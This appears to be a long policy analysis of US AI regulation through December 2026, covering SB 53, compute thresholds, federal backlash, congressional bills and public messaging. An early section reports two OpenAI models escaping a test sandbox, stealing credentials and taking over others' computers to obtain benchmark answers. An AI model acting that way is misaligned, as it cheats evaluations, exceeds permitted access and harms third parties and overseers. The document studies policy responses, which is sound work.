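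Lobbying also shaped SB 53. To satisfy opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Winshell (2025) likewise concluded in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that pressure from the technology industry had weakened the bill. Between 2024 and 2025 the bill lost its ban on dangerous releases, its shutdown requirement and its audits, but it should have become stricter if fear had driven the process.

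### The incident that SB 53 missed

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet. OpenAI had reduced or switched off their usual safety restrictions to test their hacking skills. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated the test from the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. They then stole credentials and took over other people's computers to get those answers. This is very close to the loss of control that supporters of SB 1047 had warned about, but according to Pho, state officials concluded that it fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold.

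One likely reason is the law's definition of a reportable incident. The Assembly's paper summarises it as an incident that results in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if that materially raises catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue over whether the escape qualified. The models' size may be another reason. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has blamed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for leaving the attack outside the law, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

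Wiener says Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. That wording fits the attack much better. But SB 1047 used the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53, so if the models were too small for SB 53, they would have been too small for SB 1047 as well.

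If a law requires reports only after deaths, legislators learn about near misses from the news, if at all. NASA, by contrast, had its engineers' records of eroded seals. In November 2026 a panel of experts recommended that California widen the range of reportable incidents and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also proposed that officials, rather than AI companies, choose each model's auditor. An employee of METR, a non-profit that tests models, had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

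### Why lawmakers counted operations

All these laws and bills used a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of operations used in training, to define which models they covered.

| Measure | Threshold | Other condition | Who could change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | The Secretary of Commerce |
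| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | None, and the Commission can add smaller models | The European Commission |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |

The thresholds were based on the size of the leading models in 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The European threshold therefore covered GPT-4 and anything larger, while the American one was about five times higher than that estimate and covered only the next generation of models. Nobody had measured a danger that starts at either threshold. Legislators set speed limits and drinking ages in much the same way, by choosing a round number near the point where they start to worry, though Hanna and Bender might call the thresholds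 arbitrary.

Counting operations has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, but can't test a model's abilities until it exists. Each operation costs money, so a high threshold exempts universities and nearly all start-ups. Larger training runs had also reliably produced more capable models for years. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that compute works well as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but not as a measure of how dangerous they are. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit laboratory, replied to such proposals the same year that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for thresholds to work.

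Evidence for Hooker's point was available early. The think tank CNAS projected that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold each year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and the rest from better algorithms, but only the algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. If algorithms alone cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 4 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ ÷ 27), which is below even the European threshold.

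### Capable models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", in which he revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported the figure. According to McCandlish, these models include some that advanced the frontier of AI, and outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing Anthropic used.

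Kaplan also compared models' abilities with their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further on tasks such as coding (lower is better). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, yet o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 scored 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A limit based on pretraining would have restricted GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. The comparison does not apply exactly to compute thresholds, because SB 53 also counts the operations in later training, but it helps explain how a fairly small model can overtake a large one.

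SB 53 still requires a company with one model above the threshold to publish its safety practices, but the duties for frontier models do not apply to the company's smaller models, however capable they are. Biden's reporting rules would not have covered those models either. The European threshold would cover any that used more than 10²⁵ operations. Some of the Claude models used far less than 10²⁶, but it is unclear from Kaplan's statement how many of those used less than 10²⁵.

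Thresholds also leave out the computing a model uses after training. The British institute's research on AI agents suggests that such computing matters more as agents take on longer tasks. Two companies could run the same model, one for an hour and the other for a week on thousands of chips, and face very different dangers.

Anthropic's figures deserve some trust because it published numbers that developers normally keep secret from competitors. McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks it trains more efficiently, and the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. However, Anthropic supported SB 53 with the higher threshold, and when it tells legislators to look at capabilities instead of compute, it is also proposing tests that it knows how to run.

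### The reply that thresholds were provisional

Defenders of the thresholds say they were meant to be temporary. The documents support this. Biden's order set 10²⁶ only until the Secretary of Commerce came up with something better. European legislators wrote in the AI Act's preamble that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and they let the Commission designate a smaller model if other evidence shows it is as capable. SB 1047 would have left later thresholds to a state agency, with regulations subject to a board's approval. McCandlish says Anthropic described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed SB 53.

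The drafters in 2023 expected the number to go out of date and said so, which is a good answer to the charge that they were ignorant. This defense works less well for SB 53. In March 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, a statement the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. That model would have fallen below both the computing and cost thresholds in SB 1047. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which used less computing in pretraining than its predecessor, according to an estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. So when Newsom signed SB 53 in September, there was already public evidence that 10²⁶ would miss important models.

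That evidence could be read another way. Transformer's article attributed the change partly to a shortage of chips, since a model a hundred times the size of GPT-4 would have tied up about half of OpenAI's supply for three months. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks such figures, expected the growth in size to resume, and legislators could reasonably have believed them. But the legislators also made the threshold harder to correct. In July 2025 the bill still let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final law, a state department advises on the definitions every year, but the legislature must pass a new law to change them. A provisional rule needs someone who can revise it quickly, and this one was worse informed because of the politics of limiting officials' discretion,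 an approach that critics such as Thierer generally favour.

All the errors described here made the rules too lax. Critics who want fewer rules had predicted that fear would lead governments to regulate too much. Newsom was more accurate when he warned in his veto message that dangerous models might fall below the threshold.

### Whether catastrophe displaced laws on near-term harms

SB 1047 was the only bill on catastrophic AI risk that California's legislature passed in 2024. Newsom vetoed it and, around the same time, signed what his office counted as 17 other laws on generative AI, which covered subjects such as election deepfakes, performers' digital likenesses and AI-generated child abuse images. In 2025 he signed SB 53 along with laws on companion chatbots and deepfake pornography. In September 2026 he signed dozens of bills, including protections for children, workers and people who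 live near data centres.

California now has laws on nearly every major area of AI policy, according to the governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom is a politician widely expected to run for president, but Jefferson Public Radio also reports that California has passed more AI bills than any other state.

Other states started with near-term harms. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, the year of the open letters, state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI, a rise of 440% in one year, and enacted 14. Three states passed laws on police use of AI, six limited its use in profiling people, and three dealt with deepfakes in political advertising. None of the paper's examples concerns extinction or loss of control.

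Congress considered 181 AI bills that year, up from 88, and passed no comprehensive law. When it did act, in 2025, it made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers the sharing of intimate deepfakes, became law six days before the Bletchley summit. The summit led to no British statute on advanced models. The European Union's AI Act contains rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses, though as first adopted it scheduled the duties for general-purpose models to begin a year before most of those for high-risk uses.

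Counting laws is a crude test, because one strong law on discrimination may matter more than ten on deepfakes. The subjects that most concern Hanna and Bender have done worse than the others in California. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers, and a broader bill on automated decisions in areas such as housing and jobs stalled in the legislature. Newsom considered the vetoed bill too broad, and business groups had opposed both bills as costly. SB 1047 faced the same obstacles. The two kinds of regulation seem to have had the same opponents, which fits Tokson and colleagues' case for a truce between supporters of each kind better than the idea that one kind crowded out the other.

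Nobody can know what California would have passed in 2024 without the long fight over SB 1047. A fairer test would compare California with similar states that never debated such a bill, to see whether they passed more laws on tenant screening or workplace software over the same period.

### Where the costs fell

The American measures were designed to spare small firms, which Thierer told Congress suffer most from complicated rules. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for which the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of revenue. SB 1047 would have exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train. Large firms would therefore have paid most of the direct costs, which fits poorly with the view that incumbents wanted regulation to keep out rivals.

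Critics of SB 1047 were more persuasive when they argued that it could indirectly harm start-ups and researchers it exempted. Other people can modify an open-source model, and its original developer might have had to answer for what they did with it. A large company that feared this might have stopped releasing models that start-ups and researchers depend on. Before the final vote, Wiener limited the original developer's responsibility once someone else had spent more than $10 million on further training. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can measure how much of the problem remained.

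Thierer has a better case against the European threshold, which has no revenue test. Epoch AI estimated that Mistral, a French start-up, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for a model it released in 2024. That is enough to subject a company far smaller than Google or OpenAI to systemic-risk duties. Showing that these duties hurt Mistral would require data on the share of revenue that it and its larger rivals each spend on compliance.

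### What policymakers know and fear

Critics who blame fear for bad rules assume that officials were frightened and did not understand the technology. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 American county, city and township officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Allowing only for sampling error, the increase was between about 12 and 24 points. Among Republicans, the share rose from 43% to 68%. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be good and 35% expected it to be bad. A year later, 22% expected it to be good and 55% bad.

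Both ChatGPT and the pause letter appeared between the two surveys, so either could have caused the change. The statement on extinction came out about halfway through the second survey, so these data may allow the same before-and-after comparison as Bullock and colleagues' survey.

The officials' specific worries were mostly about near-term harms. They most often expected more surveillance (83%), followed by misinformation (69%) and weaker data security (64%). They most favored stricter privacy rules (80%) and retraining for workers (76%). The survey supports the critics on knowledge, since 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed. But most of these officials did not expect to make such decisions soon, and they did not write any of the rules described above. Their answers are better evidence of how much American officials generally know about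 AI than of how much the drafters of SB 53 knew, who had a panel of specialists to advise them.

Povaddo, a consultancy that studies opinion among policy professionals, asked more directly about existential risk in a January 2026 survey of 151 people in the United States and 150 in the European Union who work on public policy (Povaddo, 2026). AI was considered an existential threat to humanity by 41% of the US respondents and 29% of the EU respondents. With samples this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 23 points. Povaddo recruited the participants from its own panel, paid for the survey and sells the full report for $500, so it benefits from striking results. It also counts as an expert anyone who analyses policy as part of their daily job, and many of these people may have no role in writing laws on AI.

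Even so, the Povaddo figures make it unlikely that fear of extinction is the main reason policy professionals want rules. Of the Americans, 92% supported stronger regulation, as did 70% of the Europeans, so at least half of the Americans and about four in ten of the Europeans wanted it without regarding AI as an existential threat. Far more people in both groups expected an AI-driven misinformation crisis within two years (87% and 82%) than regarded AI as an existential threat.

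Surveys like these miss how officials decide whose knowledge counts. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey reflect on serving as experts in government consultations in Britain and Canada. They compare the process to theatre, in which researchers play roles that are often ambivalent, and they found that ideas of hype and inevitability came to dominate. Their account comes from two participants who are critical of the process, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But it suggests that rules can be poorly informed even when officials consult many experts, if everyone consulted assumes that AI will advance quickly and that the only question is how to manage it. Industry forecasts of rapid progress and warnings of extinction both encourage that assumption. Including more tenants and workers in consultations would make it more likely that someone questions it.

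## Political backlash against AI safety in 2025 and the return of regulation in 2026

In 2025 the US government stopped treating AI safety as a reason to regulate, and Britain removed "safety" from its AI institute's name. Opponents of regulation ridiculed warnings of extinction, but that year's official documents contain much more about China, economic growth and left-wing bias. Officials also kept some work on catastrophic risks while dropping work on discrimination and misinformation. Congress took up regulation again in 2026, mostly after AI agents hacked real companies. By early December, however, it had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models.

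### The reversals of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including its reporting rules for the largest models. Republicans had promised this in their July 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that made American dominance the goal of AI policy and called for systems free of ideological bias. Neither the new order nor the platform's passage on AI mentions extinction.

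On 11 February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance spoke at a summit in Paris, part of the series begun at Bletchley Park. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*), but added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window" (The Daily Signal, 2025). Much of the speech attacked European regulation, including rules on online speech. Vance also made a version of Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, saying that when a large company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle.

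On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or help make chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse images. America's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Both institutes continued to test advanced models.

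Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on managing AI risks. But it also recommended testing the most advanced models for dangers to national security and funding research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

The administration and its allies then tried to stop states from regulating AI. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into that year's budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 to 1, after objections from Republican governors and from campaigners for children and musicians. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and exempted child safety laws from the federal override he wanted Congress to pass.

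The White House went as far as opposing a Republican's AI bill in Utah. State representative Doug Fiefia proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans, and those with popular chatbots to also publish plans to protect children. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's broad framing, which included child protection, did not win the administration over. It doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with voters, since he beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

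### Whether extinction talk discredited AI safety

The best evidence that extinction warnings contributed to the backlash comes from David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. In August 2025 he wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because they predicted that one company's AI would improve itself and leave every rival behind, whereas the leading models had stayed close together. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology. Sacks replied that Anthropic was using "fear-mongering" to get rules that suited it, and blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said hurt start-ups. A senior official was therefore using extinction warnings as a reason to oppose ordinary legislation, as critics of the warnings had predicted.

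Both posts came months after the revocation and the Paris speech, so at most they show what Sacks already thought when he helped make the policy. The cuts also fit this explanation poorly. Officials dropped work on bias and misinformation, which Republicans associate with the left, and kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks. If they had mainly been reacting to exaggerated talk of catastrophe, they would more likely have dropped research on catastrophe and kept the work on present harms. Measures against present harms did better when both parties supported them. In May 2025, for example, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent.

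A change of government explains the American timing better than anything else, but it doesn't explain Britain, where Labour had been in office since July 2024 and had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Kyle renamed the institute three days after Vance's speech, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The British government wanted investment from American AI companies and good relations with Washington, so it may have been following the American change more than its own judgement.

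Competition with China also mattered. On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones and seemed to have cost much less to train. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an administration focused on winning the AI race against China, which treated burdensome regulation as an obstacle. But the race did not override every other concern. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, even though this could help China catch up (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

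That decision suggests that lobbying was at least as important as China. Andreessen had supported Trump's campaign, and Sacks was himself an investor. Company leaders had also changed their message. Altman proposed licences for powerful models to the Senate in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Politicians who heard both statements had some reason to doubt the first. The companies may therefore have done more to discredit the warnings than the warnings' own wording did.

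Leading the Future, the industry's largest political committee, started in August 2025, too late to have caused the main reversals. It had more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It first set out to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, and Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Such spending may have deterred some legislators from regulating AI, but showing how many would require evidence on votes and abandoned bills.

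### The agent attacks and the White House accord

Congress had begun to reconsider before the events of summer 2026. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined safety rules for the largest models with research, education and training programmes, and would have overridden some state laws for three years. Groups from industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

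Then OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and in September Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to pass a basic safety law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But on 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded rules that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulation out of self-interest, whereas Trump opposed regulation even though he thought the companies were acting against their interests.

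Fifteen days later Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it follows its developers' intentions, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor who checks the same thing
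- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed that their models should not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. The accord also named cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats as dangers, but it did little about near-term harms apart from cybercrime.

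Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. Hanna and Bender called the voluntary commitments of 2023 toothless, and could fairly say the same of this accord. The signatories did accept that turning its four steps into law might later make sense, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The White House also created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, and by early December the force had told leading developers to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year.

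### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress put forward many AI bills that summer and autumn. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three more detailed proposals. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee tests of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

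| | FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Jacobs and Beyer, Democrats, and Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Outside assessment, but no binding federal safety standard | Government approval before release | Government safety standards for both internal use and release |
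| Near-term harms | Mostly left to other laws | Mostly left to other bills | Partly covered, by making developers liable for what their models do to third parties |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised without its original Republican co-author | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have required developers to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, which California's SB 53 does not clearly require. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, provided the models were large enough. However, the bill used the same compute threshold as SB 53, and would have let the regulator raise it but not lower it to keep up with better algorithms.

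The drafters also told assessors to weigh the likelihood and size of a model's benefits against those of its catastrophic risks. Thierer says frightened lawmakers neglect such trade-offs. But this comparison would be hard to make for extinction, because few products' benefits could outweigh even a small chance of killing everyone, and two competent assessors might disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand.

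In November Trahan reworked the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. She also expanded incident reporting and added audits of recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. The oversight requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

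These proposals leave discrimination, job loss and children's safety mostly to other legislation. In June, Schiff and a Republican colleague introduced a separate bill to protect children from chatbots (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks federal AI bills, recorded that a bill on AI impersonation fraud had not advanced past introduction by August. Bills on catastrophic risk and bills on other harms were both making little progress in Congress, so there is little sign that concern about catastrophe was crowding out the other issues.

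Haste may have weakened the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. But it excludes incidents that occur during structured tests and covers only systems offered to outsiders. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted, so the bill, like SB 53, might not have applied to it.

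### Anthropic's leaked bill

Critics in both camps suspect that companies warn of catastrophe so they can write their own rules. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, is a good test of this suspicion. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the most prominent warning of the year.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways. Outside evaluators would need no licence and would certify themselves. A researcher at LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the judgement of the department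 or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm from allowing it. The draft would also override the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, and the department could never set standards for what counts as safe.

This is the strongest evidence so far for the suspicion. Anthropic, which had warned of catastrophe, proposed rules that would have made it harder for governments to stop its products. Its draft did have better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on automated AI research. Hashim also relays a less cynical explanation from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that Anthropic feared a hostile administration would use strict rules against it. The draft also doesn't fit Andreessen's version of the theory, in which large companies want burdensome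 licences that only they can afford, because it would have lightened the burden on every developer.

Whatever the motive, the attempt failed. Safety campaigners attacked the draft at once, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. On 30 November Amodei outlined a stricter approach in which the government could block unsafe models and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to develop their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). All three of the main congressional proposals were tougher than the leaked draft. The warnings may have helped Anthropic be heard, but they did not let it decide the outcome. They probably made its position more difficult to defend, because critics could compare the draft with what Amodei had said about the danger.

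### Whether warnings or incidents moved politicians

Dated statements give some idea of what lawmakers were responding to.

| Date, 2026 | Action | What came before it, or what its sponsors cited |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Great American AI Act draft | Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the September warnings had happened |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier |
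| August | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | The AI employees' letter of July, and the attack |
| 9 September | Stop Rogue AI Act announced | The attack |
| 13 September | Schiff's call for legislation | Experts' warnings, rogue agents and jobs |
| 15 September | Letter from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Attacks by rogue agents |
| 19 November | SAFE AI Act outline | Incidents and warnings |

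Lawmakers cited the incidents more often than the warnings. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill on testing advanced AI in September 2025, before any of these attacks, but it had not received a vote. They wrote in their letter that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Schiff said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years, but he introduced the MONITOR Act only after the summer's attacks.

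Warnings persuaded some lawmakers. The sponsors of the August bill said it responded "directly" to the AI employees' July letter (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Solender credits September's "doomsday warnings" with reviving older bills. When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline, Sara Jacobs talked about models that hack other companies, while Don Beyer cited recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

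Politicians give the reasons they expect to sound convincing, and a hacking attack is easier to defend to voters as a reason for regulation than a forecast of extinction. The attacks do seem to have made regulation urgent, but the contents of the bills suggest that the warnings influenced what lawmakers thought they should regulate. The SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act both include rules on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei and the AI employees had warned about. Nothing about the attack on Hugging Face required such rules.

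November's congressional elections gave politicians another reason to act. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centres. Because the poll combined AI and data centres, some of those voters may have cared about electricity bills rather than rogue AI agents.

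### What had become law by December 2026

Congress had enacted almost nothing on catastrophic risk. In July, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills taken from the Great American AI Act, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules for the largest models were not among them and went to another committee as the FRONTIER Act. Congress had passed the law on intimate images and, in its annual defence act of December 2025, some provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, as Tech Policy Press reported.

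The states went further, despite the administration's opposition. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect in January 2027, and Illinois would require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. Connecticut passed a narrower law that protects whistleblowers and requires companies to have internal channels for reporting risks.

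Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. With 56 seats in the Senate, they will still need some Republican votes to reach the 60 that most legislation requires, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

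## How audiences respond to near-term, extinction and combined messages

In October 2025, Americans who had to choose between warnings about AI found those about jobs and children most compelling and those about extinction least compelling. But people who read only a warning about catastrophe tended to become more worried and more supportive of regulation. In focus groups in summer 2026, a script that moved from present problems to future ones did well with both liberals and conservatives. However, no experiment has compared a combined message with each of its parts, and nearly all these tests measured persuasion rather than trust.

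### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last.

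The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each participant therefore saw each message about three times, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample.

One way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose a message about jobs appeared 3,500 times, and people chose it as most compelling 1,400 times and as least compelling 700 times. Its score would be (1,400 − 700) / 3,500, or 0.2. A message about extinction with those two counts swapped would score −0.2. If everyone chose at random, every message would score about zero.

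The method stops people from rating everything as very important, as they often do in ordinary surveys. But the scores are relative, so some theme has to come last even if all are persuasive. Suppose 20% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 30% would sign after reading about jobs and 29% after reading about extinction. The two messages would work almost equally well, but if most people slightly preferred the one about jobs, extinction would still score much lower. One message would also rank first even if all 18 were useless. To measure whether messages change people's minds, researchers need a control group or answers from the same people before and after, and this test had neither.

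The results also varied between demographic groups. Existential risk came last or second to last in most of them but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues claim in their abstract that it performed worst in every group. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Those messages are also about catastrophe, so people were not simply rejecting messages about large disasters.

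Three messages are also very few for judging a whole theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that the theme would have averaged about zero without it. Weak wording might likewise explain part of the poor score for existential risk, although the researchers found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and all four want the public to demand protection from AI's catastrophic risks. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. Their result is more credible because it goes against the message that persuaded them, but it also supports the campaign strategy they recommend, which is to win people over by emphasizing everyday harms.

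### Why people might turn away from extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the low score. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. The researchers say they inferred these reasons from work on other topics and have no direct evidence about AI.

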